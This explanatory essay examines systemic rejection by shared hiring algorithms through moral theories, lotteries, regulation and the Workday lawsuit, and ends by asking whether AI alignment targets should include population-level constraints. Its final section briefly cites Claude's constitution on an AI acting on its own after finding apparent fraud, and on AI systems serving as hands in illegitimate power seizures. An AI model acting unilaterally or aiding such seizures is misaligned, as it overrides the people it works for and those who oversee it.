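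A vendor that assessed nearly every worker in a country might itself belong to the basic structure. That would depend more on how deeply it shaped people's prospects and whether they could avoid it than on how many people it affected. People whom pymetrics turned down, for example, could still apply to employers that didn't use it. Rawls denies in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that numbers alone determine which principles apply. Even a vendor that nobody could avoid would be only one part of the basic structure, so Rawls's principles would apply to its effects combined with those of taxes, schools and other institutions.

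### Arbitrary rejection by one employer and by all

Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2022) are more sympathetic to Maya's complaint, but they first argue that an employer doesn't wrong applicants merely by choosing among them arbitrarily, for instance by interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. By "arbitrary" they mean that the method serves the employer's aims badly. Such an employer will hire worse staff than it could have, but it has no duty to applicants to run its business well. It does wrong them if it breaks a promise about how it will choose, or if it rejects them because of their race, but arbitrariness isn't what makes those acts wrong.

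Creel and Hellman's view conflicts with the idea behind individual fairness. Suppose an employer's software accepts one good accountant and rejects another who is equally good. Dwork and colleagues would call this unfair to the rejected accountant. Creel and Hellman think it shows only that the software is worse at its task than it could be, which is a problem for the employer but doesn't wrong the accountant.

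Creel and Hellman reach a different verdict when many employers use the same software. A rejection can then exclude someone from a whole sector, and they hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. The need is greater when the software covers more of the sector and the opportunity matters more to people's lives. If the software is arbitrary, the exclusion has no justification. Accuracy provides some, because it helps employers achieve their aims, but this may not be enough if the exclusion is severe.

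Creel and Hellman argue only briefly that broad exclusion is morally wrong. They point out that it can stunt people's abilities, limit their freedom or keep them at the bottom of a social hierarchy, so many moral theories would object to it.

It is also unclear who wrongs Maya if no single employer owes her a well-chosen method. The duty might fall on whoever can change the whole system, such as the vendor or a regulator. Or an employer's duties might depend on what other employers do. One farm can take water from a river without harming anyone, but if a hundred farms do it and the river starts to run dry, each has a reason to take less. Similarly, an employer could have a reason not to buy the software all its competitors use.

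The mistaken rejections are a harder case for this argument than they seem, because any selection method makes some mistakes, and Creel and Hellman don't count software as arbitrary just because it is wrong about one person. If the vendor's model is the best available, the ten employers can say that using it serves their aims. Creel and Hellman answer that several models are often about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Where that is true, the employers would lose little or nothing by using different models, so their aims can't justify making the same mistake about Maya ten times.

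This answer doesn't help Maya when she deserves the rejections. Every accurate model would reject her, so she could get an accounting job only if an employer hired her even though she couldn't do it. The rejections also shut her out of only accounting, not all work.

Neither version requires Maya to belong to a group that suffers discrimination. In a 2025 talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar*, Creel discussed whether this kind of unfairness depends on a link with bias. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she argues in an unpublished manuscript that discrimination can't account for all the harms of monoculture.

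### Could the people rejected everywhere refuse the system?

The manuscript draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Whether someone's objection is reasonable depends partly on how much the alternatives would burden everyone else. Creel argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject monoculture, provided that a feasible alternative that imposes little burden would reduce such exclusion without shifting it onto others.

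Whether the argument succeeds depends on what these people lose. If they lose the chance to have a human recruiter consider their applications, independent decisions easily meet Creel's condition, because far fewer people are then screened out everywhere. But if they miss out on a job, and the number of jobs is fixed, independent decisions only change who goes without one. Hedden and Raghavan care mainly about jobs, so the argument does not persuade them.

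A contractualist could also compare people's chances of a job. Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 400 jobs. If a shared model always puts the same people at the top, 400 applicants are certain of a job and 600 have no chance. Switching to independent decisions that gave everyone a 40% chance would raise the chances of the 600 by 40 percentage points and lower those of the 400 by 60 points. The 400 have the stronger complaint if we compare how much each person loses, but the 600 do if we compare how badly off each person would be, because having no chance is worse than having a 40% chance.

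The comparison also assumes that the model's ranking determines people's chances even if nobody has seen it. If chances depend only on what people know, everyone has a 40% chance under either system until the ranking is released, and nobody has a complaint about their chances before then.

The contractualist argument does distinguish the two versions of Maya's story. If the number of jobs is fixed and the model has wrongly rejected her, someone else has a job only because of that error, and it seems less reasonable for that person to insist on keeping the advantage. If Maya can't do accounts, any arrangement that got her an accounting job would place a significant burden on her employer and its clients.

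### Too few ways through

*Algorithmic Pluralism*, which Creel wrote with Shomik Jain and two other researchers, considers the structure of opportunities as a whole. It adopts Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which are narrow places that people must pass through to reach things they value.

Fishkin discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society in which warriors receive all the wealth and esteem. At 16, everyone takes a test of strength, endurance, bravery and strategy. The children of warriors do better because they have had better food and training. Even if the society gave every child the same upbringing in warrior skills, someone whose talent is for music or mathematics would still have no way to succeed. Fishkin thinks opportunities have to be varied as well as equal.

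He judges bottlenecks by their severity and their legitimacy. Severity depends on how many people and opportunities a bottleneck affects (its pervasiveness) and how firmly it controls them (its strictness). An absolute bar is stricter than a preference. Legitimacy is how well justified the bottleneck is, which depends on how accurate the test is and whether it is a suitable basis for the decision. Jain and his co-authors argue that a very severe bottleneck calls for action even if it is legitimate.

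This applies even to deserved rejections, though it needn't mean hiring people who can't do the job. Literacy, for example, is a legitimate requirement for many jobs, but a society can respond to the severity of that requirement by teaching more people to read or by having more good jobs that don't require it. Likewise, Maya's inability to do accounts doesn't give an accounting firm a reason to hire her, but it does give society a reason to make sure she has other ways to earn a decent living.

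The mistaken rejections are less legitimate, because the model is wrong about the applicant. How severe they are depends on the vendor's share of the market. Pymetrics was a fairly strict bottleneck but not a very pervasive one, because its clients were a small part of the labour market and some of its models recommended even the least successful applicant in Bommasani and colleagues' test.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* treats having many decision-makers, procedures, criteria or kinds of model as useful only if it produces pluralism of opportunity. This means that people with different characteristics have several chances to get things they value. To show that one algorithm can be enough, the paper imagines a very rich society where a single algorithm rewards 99% of people and leaves out a different 1% each year. But ten employers with ten different vendors provide little pluralism of opportunity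 if their models all reject the same people.

One argument for having many routes is that they give people more freedom to shape their own lives. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture always reduces that freedom. They imagine that half of colleges accept only the SAT and the other half only the ACT, a rival admissions test. A student with time to prepare for just one test can apply to only half the colleges. If every college accepted both tests, that student could apply anywhere. But a student willing to prepare for both would lose an advantage, because everyone would now compete for every college. The uniform system would therefore give some students more freedom and others less.

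Fishkin's theory partly avoids the objection that a different way of choosing among applicants doesn't create more jobs. He wants society to value a wider range of goals and roles, with less competition for each, and changing hiring software can't achieve that. His theory also implies that a society can be at fault even if no one wronged Maya in particular. *Algorithmic Pluralism* cites a similar view from Benjamin Eidelson, who thinks selecting people by their likelihood of success can be objectionable because it entrenches existing inequalities, even if it treats no individual unfairly.

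### Chances in proportion to claims

The philosopher John Broome gives a more direct reason to think that Maya herself has a complaint. As Hedden and Raghavan explain his view, people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it. If their claims are unequal, their chances should be proportional to the strength of their claims. Suppose two people apply for a job, and one has a claim nine times as strong as the other's, perhaps because of better qualifications. On Broome's view, the stronger candidate should have a 90% chance of getting the job and the weaker one a 10% chance.

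Broome's view resembles individual fairness because, on both, it is unfair for one of two nearly equal people to be certain to succeed while the other is certain to fail. Broome's view is more demanding, since he also says what the chances should be. An employer that gives no one a chance satisfies individual fairness, but it is unfair on Broome's view if anyone has a claim to the job. If Maya has some claim to each of the ten jobs, then on Broome's view it is unfair for her to have no chance at any of them.

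Hedden and Raghavan reply first that polyculture doesn't guarantee anyone a chance. If every firm's algorithm always gives the same answer and the order in which the firms hire is settled, each applicant is either certain to get a job or certain not to. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates Ana, Ben, Carl, while Firm 2 ranks them Ana, Carl, Ben. Ana and Carl get the two jobs if Firm 1 hires first, and Ana and Ben get them if Firm 2 does. Here, chance plays a role only if the hiring order is uncertain. A shared algorithm can also introduce chance by including some randomness.

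Hedden and Raghavan also question whether unequal claims call for a lottery at all. Applicants differ in merit, so perhaps fairness requires giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim. Broome finds it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance, but they say he offers no further argument. His intuition is strong when two applicants are almost equal, but much weaker when one is a surgeon and the other has never studied medicine. It therefore supports Maya's complaint about mistaken rejections far better than her complaint about deserved ones.

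In their last reply, Hedden and Raghavan accept Broome's view. Even if the ideal is a weighted lottery, a system with no lottery may come closer to it than a badly weighted lottery does. If two applicants' fair chances of getting a job are 90% and 10%, giving it to the stronger applicant for certain is closer to the ideal than tossing a coin. This depends on how unequal the applicants' claims are.

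| Fair chances | How far off each person's chance is if the stronger applicant is certain to get the job | How far off it is if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 10 points | 40 points |
| 75% and 25% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 60% and 40% | 40 points | 10 points |

Always choosing the person with the stronger claim comes closer than a coin toss to giving people chances in proportion to their claims only if that claim is more than three times as strong as the weaker one. The ratio in Hedden and Raghavan's example is well above three, but Broome was defending the chances of people whose claims are almost equal. Polyculture may also come closer to proportional chances than a coin toss, since stronger applicants are likely to impress more firms.

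The table assumes that the shared model picks the stronger applicant. If the fair chances are 90% and 10% and the model picks the weaker applicant, each person's chance is 90 points off. If this happens in a fifth of such cases, the average distance from the fair chances is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90, or 26 points, which is still better than the coin toss. But that average includes the strong applicants the model rejects, whose chance falls from 90% to zero.

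Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that algorithmic fairness should be about this kind of thing. Real systems never achieve an ideal distribution, so one also has to ask whether the departures from it fall unfairly on some people. They compare demographic groups because this unfairness is hard to detect among individuals. Such a test would miss Maya unless the model also misjudged many people in her group. But their reasoning extends naturally to her mistaken rejections, since a shared model makes her bear the same error ten times. If an ideal system would also have rejected her, she has no departure to complain about.

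Broome's view can even favour monoculture. In Peng and Garg's simulation with 1,000 applicants, a shared score gave each applicant a chance of a job equal to their true value. If an applicant's value measures their claim, these are exactly the proportions Broome recommends. The random error in the shared score worked like a weighted lottery, whereas the 25 independent firms almost always identified the better applicants. Someone who thinks fairness requires hiring the best people would therefore prefer the independent firms.

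Treating the error as a lottery is easier to accept for one round of hiring than for a career. If employers keep using the same score, the same error counts against an unlucky applicant every time they apply.

### Does everyone get a turn?

A lasting disadvantage seems worse than a single bad year, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that polyculture would produce more turnover. In their model, polyculture does have one extra source of variation, because the order in which firms hire can affect who gets a job.

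However, polyculture can fail to reward improvement. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates Ana, Ben, Carl, and Firm 2 ranks them Ben, Ana, Carl. Each firm has one job, so Carl gets nothing. The next year Carl has improved, and Firm 1 ranks them Ana, Carl, Ben, while Firm 2 ranks them Ben, Carl, Ana. Carl has moved up at both firms but still has no job, because each firm hires its first choice. If the firms had shared a ranking, moving from third place to second would have gotten him a job.

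Fairness requires more or less turnover in who gets hired, depending on what gives people a claim to a job. If claims come from need, someone who has just found work needs the next job less, and Maya's claim grows the longer she is unemployed. If claims come from merit, the people who get jobs gain experience, which strengthens their claims the next time. Anyone who counts only merit may have to accept that the same people keep getting hired, even if they got their first jobs by luck.

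Improvement also helps only if the model can detect it. If Maya can't do accounts, she can take a course, and a good shared model would then recommend her to all ten employers. But if she could do the jobs all along, she doesn't know what to change. Correcting the model would make all ten jobs available to her, but only the vendor can correct it, and the vendor may never learn that the model was wrong about her.

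## What can designers and regulators do about aggregate effects?

A vendor can change how decisions combine even if it can't tell which applicants its model has misjudged. For example, it can add some randomness or give different employers different models. Regulators could require such changes, but most current rules cover each job or system separately.

### Choosing the task before the person

In Dwork and Ilvento's advertising example, a grocery company takes Nina's advertising space 80% of the time and Ruth's 20%, so Nina sees a job advertisement less often than Ruth, who is equally suited to the job. They propose that the website pick one of the two companies at random before either considers the user, and then let only that company decide whether to bid. If the website tosses a fair coin and the employer bids for each woman half the time, each has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of seeing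 the job advertisement. This works for any number of tasks, such as these bidding decisions, because each task is as likely to be picked for one user as for another. Multiplying two people's chances by the same fraction cannot widen the gap between them.

The website can do this without asking either company to change its bidding rule, but it shows fewer advertisements. Nina's space is now empty 35% of the time, up from 10%, and Ruth's is empty 65% of the time, up from 40%. Offering the empty space to the other company would bring back part of the problem, since Nina would then see the job advertisement 30% of the time and Ruth 45%.

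It is better to remove the competition where possible. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a school that offers a free breakfast and an SAT class at the same time. Hungry students will probably choose breakfast, however much they would gain from the class. If the school packs the breakfast in a bag, students can have both.

### Putting candidates in random order

If a bank considers loan applicants in alphabetical order and stops when the money runs out, people named Zhang do worse than people named Adams. Dwork and Ilvento propose shuffling the list first. The bank then applies its individually fair rule to each person in turn until it has granted all the available loans. If at any point there are only as many applicants left as loans, it accepts all of them.

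This preserves individual fairness but can miss the best candidates. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two places and three candidates, whom the rule accepts with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The strongest candidate is rejected if she comes last and the rule has already accepted the other two, which happens one time in twelve. Accepting her every time and tossing a coin between the other two would be just as fair.

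Bairaktari and colleagues' method adjusts everyone's original chances until they add up to the number of places, then uses the adjusted chances to draw exactly that many people. When the original chances add up to more than the number of places, as they usually would for a popular job, the employer can reduce them in two ways. It can subtract the same amount from everyone's chance, stopping at zero, or multiply everyone's chance by the same fraction.

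| Original chance | After subtracting | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |

Both columns satisfy individual fairness. If the original chances measure how good the candidates are, subtracting gives the employer a better hire on average (0.78, against 0.65 for multiplying). Multiplying is safer if the scores may not measure what the employer needs. The choice also matters to candidates who are weak on paper. If the fourth candidate applies to ten such employers and they draw independently, the candidate has a 65% chance of at least one place under multiplication and no chance under subtraction.

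Shuffling requires the employer to have the whole list of candidates first. If candidates arrive over several weeks, the employer can reject some at once but has to keep others waiting. Bairaktari and colleagues show that the number waiting need not grow with the number of applicants. If there are ten places, and two people's chances may differ by up to 0.01 more than the fair limit, about 120 people would have to wait.

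### Lotteries near the cut-off

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that chance should often play a part when there are too few places for everyone who deserves one. They draw on Broome's view that someone with a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance. They also argue that predictions are uncertain, and that a fixed ranking treats them as certain.

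A lottery among all applicants would sometimes pick a very weak candidate over an excellent one. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some places to the strongest candidates and filling the rest by a weighted lottery among people near the cut-off.

Suppose an employer has two interviews to offer, and its model estimates that the top three applicants have chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 of passing. Normally it would interview the top two and expect 1.5 passes. With a lottery, it interviews the first applicant and draws between the other two, with a 60% chance of an interview for the second and 40% for the third. It can then expect 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.42 passes, about 5% fewer.

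If ten employers use the same scores for the same applicants, the third applicant gets no interviews without a lottery. If each employer runs its own lottery, the third applicant has a 99.4% chance of at least one interview, and the second applicant loses some interviews but is almost certain to get at least one. If all ten employers share a single draw, the third applicant still has a 60% chance of getting none.

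To estimate how much a partial lottery reduces accuracy on real data, Jain and colleagues used Swiss records from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people. They used models to pick the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year, who might then get help finding work. About 44% of everyone in the data stayed unemployed that long, compared with 63.3% of those picked. Deciding half of the places by lottery lowered the second figure by only 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small because the models could barely distinguish between people near the cut-off.

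In a separate simulation, claims followed a bell curve and each decision-maker saw them with a little noise. With more than two decision-makers, giving up 2% of expected value cut systemic rejection by more than 20%.

The lottery still leaves sharp boundaries. In the Swiss example, the top 12.5% were certain of a place, the next 25% had about an even chance and the remaining 62.5% had no chance. The lottery replaced one jump from zero to certainty with two jumps of about half that size, so nearly identical people can still have very different chances. It also doesn't help Maya if the vendor's mistake puts her far below the cut-off, because she never enters the draw.

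Jain and colleagues propose two ways to reach people like her. One is to retrain the model on different random samples of the data. Anyone selected by every version gets a place, and those selected by only some versions enter a lottery weighted by how many versions selected them. With one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery with a loss of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size near the cut-off.

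The other method looks for people who are unlike anyone in the training data, since the model has little basis for judging them. It then holds a lottery among all of them for the places that members of the group would have won. In the Swiss data this group was a fifth of the population but shared only 1% to 3% of the places, so each member's chance was between about 1% and 4%. This helps someone with a low score, but an unusual person with a high score swaps a certain place for a very small chance, which seems a large loss to impose on someone for being hard to predict.

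Jain and colleagues don't recommend lotteries for every decision. A criminal court, for example, has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and it doesn't have a limited number of acquittals to share out. They also don't think inconsistent human judgment is a good substitute for a lottery, because human biases can make the same people lose repeatedly.

### Different models for different employers

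Employers could also make their decisions somewhat more independent of each other by using different models. The retrained Swiss models suggest roughly how much this would help. Jain and colleagues trained eleven versions of each type of model on random halves of the training data, and each version picked the top quarter. Their results imply the following shares of the population.

| Type of model | Picked by all eleven | Picked by some | Picked by none |
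|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 21.5% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Random forest | 17.0% | 15.0% | 68.0% |
| Decision tree | 6.6% | 39.0% | 54.4% |

A single model would reject 75% of people. With eleven logistic regressions, almost 72% of people would still be rejected by all eleven, so a vendor that retrained the same simple model for each client would hardly reduce systemic rejection. Decision trees disagree much more, and a single tree was only 1.4 percentage points less accurate than a random forest. These models all used the same information about each person, so models built on different information might disagree more.

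Regulators could also limit one vendor's share of a sector. If no vendor may serve more than 40% of employers, there must be at least three vendors. Suppose there are three, and each vendor's model rejects 40% of applicants. If the models' decisions are independent, someone who applies to one client of each vendor has a 6.4% chance of being rejected by all three, compared with 40% if all the employers use the same model. But competing products often make the same mistakes, as Toups and colleagues found with commercial AI systems.

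Bommasani and colleagues warn that standard measures of market concentration are a poor guide to systemic rejection. Models may reject the same people even when they come from different vendors, and a single vendor's models may differ a great deal. A cap on market share could leave each vendor with less data, which would make small groups easier to miss.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor how much employers depend on the same vendors and that policymakers decide how much dependence is acceptable, but they don't propose a cap. Besides rejection, they are concerned about outages and competition for workers. In 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used one vendor, HireVue, so a long outage there could delay hiring across the country. Competing employers aren't allowed to agree on wages, and pooling their data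 to train one vendor's models might weaken competition for workers in a similar way.

### Can a rule about the pattern be unfair to individuals?

A population-level constraint can break individual fairness. In an example scaled down from Dwork and Ilvento, a college has ten places and must give at least half of them to members of a small group. That group has five members, and another group has 25. The groups are equally able, so each person in the small group has five exact equals in the large one. To meet the quota, the college has to admit all five members of the small group, which leaves five places for the other 25 people. Equally able applicants then have chances of 1 and 1/5, although individual fairness requires their chances to be the same.

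A smaller quota would do less damage.

| Places reserved for the small group | Chance for its members | Average chance for the large group |
|---|---|---|
| None, everyone treated alike | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 28% |
| 4 | 80% | 24% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |

The conflict arises because the quota reserves far more places for the small group than its share of the applicants. Equal selection rates would cause no conflict, because the groups are equally able. The quota need not have anything to do with discrimination. For instance, a college might need half of its students to pay full fees. Someone who thinks the metric underrates the small group would also deny that these applicants are equals.

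A rule against systemic rejection could cause a similar problem. Suppose the law required every applicant to get an offer from at least one of ten employers. Maya has nine rejections, and Tom, who is equally suited to the tenth job, already has an offer elsewhere. The tenth employer must accept Maya but may reject Tom, so it can treat two equals differently because of what other employers decided. The rule may make the overall outcome fairer, much as Dwork and Ilvento's orchestra could make up for the football team's choices, but it would also force the last employer to accept people who can't do the job.

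A limit on the overall rate of systemic rejection would be less intrusive. A vendor might have to keep that rate below some multiple of the independence baseline, which it could do by using separate lotteries or more varied models. It would not owe any particular person an acceptance. The limit would have to allow for real differences in merit, which also push the rate above the baseline.

### What do existing laws measure?

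The US four-fifths guideline compares groups' selection rates for one job at a time. Even modest pooling across jobs can hide adverse impact. In the pymetrics data, Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs had a combined impact ratio of 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately. A low ratio can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

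On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Under that theory, a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. The order doesn't repeal the anti-discrimination statutes, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

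New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. A vendor can give the auditor records from many employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example seems to merge them all before computing the ratios that compare groups. If the records identified applicants consistently, they could also show which people every employer rejected, but the audit uses them only for the group comparison.

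The city can fine violators up to $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that this freedom has limited the law's effect. Mills also reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

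The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which places duties on both the vendor and the employer. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027. The Act might help uncover systemic rejection because it regulates vendors, who hold records from many employers. But it doesn't require vendors to count the people rejected by all their clients.

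### Can applicants sue the vendor?

*Mobley v. Workday* is the US case closest to Maya's complaint. Derek Mobley says Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Suing each employer separately would hide what the rejections had in common. The court has let Mobley argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says this theory could greatly expand vendors' liability.

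In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join an age discrimination claim against Workday. She found that Workday's sorting and ranking amounted to a unified policy and that the applicants were "alike in the central way that matters", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Workday has argued that US age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim at all, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

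The case grew in June 2026, when Lin allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens people out using signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) also reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

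On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse the plaintiffs' proposed nationwide classes and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

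Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. Workday also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. If so, a software monoculture may not explain the rejections. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection are likely to have done badly everywhere. A better test would compare how often employers with the feature rejected the same applicants as one another with how often employers without it did, after adjusting for their rejection rates.

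The lawsuit could produce the records needed for such a test, because a court can order a vendor to hand over data from many employers. But the suit still requires a link to race, sex, age or disability. Kyle Behm, whose test results seemingly revealed a mental health condition, might have had such a claim. Maya wouldn't, because the model's mistake about her is unrelated to any of these traits.

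### How could regulators find people rejected everywhere?

US agencies mostly lack the data to track repeated rejections. Companies with at least 100 employees report their staff's demographics to the EEOC each year, but only as totals. The reports don't show who applied, so nobody can use them to follow one applicant from employer to employer. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that agencies may investigate only legally protected characteristics, which many people who are repeatedly rejected won't share.

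One proposal is for agencies to use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records. An agency could then compare the observed rate of systemic rejection with the rate expected if employers' decisions were independent, as the pymetrics study did. This comparison doesn't require knowing anyone's race or sex. However, one vendor's records would still miss applications to employers that use other vendors.

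Where privacy rules prevent this, Bommasani and colleagues propose monitoring unemployment and the length of job searches through national surveys. Search length is probably more useful, because a shared model may leave the unemployment rate unchanged if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose everyone in one city is out of work for three months of the year, while a quarter of people in another city are out of work all year. Both cities average 25% unemployment, but only the second has people who never find a job. A survey couldn't show whether hiring software was responsible.

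Bommasani and colleagues also want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to their data. The EU already requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same.

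## Should alignment targets include population-level constraints?

When an employer screens applicants with a general-purpose language model, the model's developer also influences the pattern of decisions through its alignment target, the behaviour or values it trains the model to have. A target mostly describes how the model should respond to the person or task in front of it. A population-level constraint would instead limit the combined results of all the model's decisions, such as the share of applicants whom every employer rejects.

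### What does training measure?

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the most common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same message, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers can use written principles in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude models use a document describing their intended values to write practice conversations and rank possible responses.

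Each of these judgments concerns a single conversation. If n people send messages x₁ to xₙ and the model answers with y₁ to yₙ, training tries to make this average as high as possible:

(1/n) × [r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(xₙ, yₙ)]

Here r(x, y) is the score for giving response y to message x. A population-level constraint has a different form:

F(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) ≤ c

F measures some feature of the whole set of responses, such as how many people the model steers towards one occupation, and c is the highest value of F that the constraint allows. Each response adds its own score to the average regardless of the other responses, but whether it breaks the constraint can depend on all the others.

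An average score can miss population-level effects, as the earlier example of hiring by lottery shows. Far more applicants are rejected by all ten employers when the employers share one random number than when each draws its own. Each individual decision has the same probabilities in both cases, so the expected average score is the same, and training on it cannot select for separate draws, whatever r is.

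### Advice that suits each person but not everyone

Suppose 1,000 people in one region ask the same model whether to train as an electrician or a plumber. Each person is equally suited to both trades, and each trade has 600 openings. A job as an electrician is worth 10 to each of them, a job as a plumber is worth 8, and having no job is worth 0. A rater who looks at only one conversation sees plenty of openings for electricians and gives advice to train as an electrician a score of 10.

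| | Model sends everyone to the electrician's course | Model sends 600 to the electrician's course and 400 to the plumber's |
|---|---|---|
| Average training score | 10 | 9.2 |
| People who find work | 600 | 1,000 |
| Average value people actually get | 6 | 9.2 |

Training favours the first policy, although that policy leaves 400 people without work. A constraint limiting the electrician's course to 600 people would lead to the second.

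Retraining the model on what happened to these people wouldn't solve the problem. In the new data, only 60% of trainee electricians would have found work, making the course worth 6, while the plumbing jobs would still be open. The next version would therefore send everyone to the plumber's course, again leaving 400 people without work, and the version after that might send everyone back.

The developer could instead lower the score for recommending the electrician's course. With identical users, a deduction below 2 changes nothing and a deduction above 2 sends everyone to plumbing. A deduction works better if people differ. If the extra value of becoming an electrician ranged evenly from 0 to 4, a deduction of 1.6 would mean the system recommends the course only to the 60% who gain most from it. An ordinary score can therefore sometimes enforce a cap on a total, but someone has to look at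 all the responses to find the right deduction. This method can't help with the shared lottery, where the problem is that ten decisions about one person match.

### Do language models crowd together?

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured a similar problem among AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. Each agent had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. In the main test, nine agents had one round left. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller one two, so the group could complete eight at most. A delayed status report listed the larger server as down, but every agent also saw correct evidence that it was working again.

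Agents using four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all their requests to the larger server and completed about six jobs. Agents using the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server 74% of the time, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's instructions without explaining its purpose. With GPT-6.1 Sol, groups completed 5.1 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The researchers used the same set of numbers both times, and the agents chose the larger server about equally often (160 and 158 times out of 216), so only the split of choices within each group had changed. Different numbers also helped Gemini, but made almost no difference to GPT-6 Luna and none to Claude Haiku 5.5.

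The agents could also swing back and forth like the career adviser. In a version where both servers worked throughout and the agents could see recent demand, all 16 GPT-6 Luna agents chose the larger server. The ten it couldn't serve all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all switched back to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups.

Crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had another round to try again. Similarly, career advice that sent everyone to the same course would do little damage if the region had 1,000 openings for electricians, or if people could retrain quickly and cheaply.

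### Does a developer choose a policy?

A careers adviser who recommends the electrician's course too often affects perhaps a few hundred people, but a model with the same habit affects everyone who asks it for careers advice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends Claude to have, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different needs send it similar messages.

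Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most of the senders are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude should answer. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

This exercise adds up the effects of 1,000 separate answers. It wouldn't catch the problem with the electrician's course, because the advice looks good for each person. To catch it, Claude would also have to ask what happens once all 1,000 have followed the advice. That seems a natural extension of the exercise, but a harder one, because Claude would have to predict how people's choices affect one another.

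Askell and colleagues already ask Claude to consider combined effects on some subjects. Because Claude talks with so many people, they want it to be careful about nudging users towards its own views, which could lead to a "homogenization of views". They also worry about illegitimate seizures of power, which in the past needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. They ask Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the hands that such a plan requires. Both passages concern patterns across society, but neither sets a numerical limit.

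Copies of a model can repeat one another's mistakes, which is another reason to consider their combined effects. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations", which may make them harder to correct. They give this as a reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own, for instance if it finds apparent evidence of fraud while working for a company. It is also a reason to limit systemic rejection, since a model may misjudge Maya at every employer that uses it. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made ten models' hiring choices more alike, so developers have some influence over systemic rejection.

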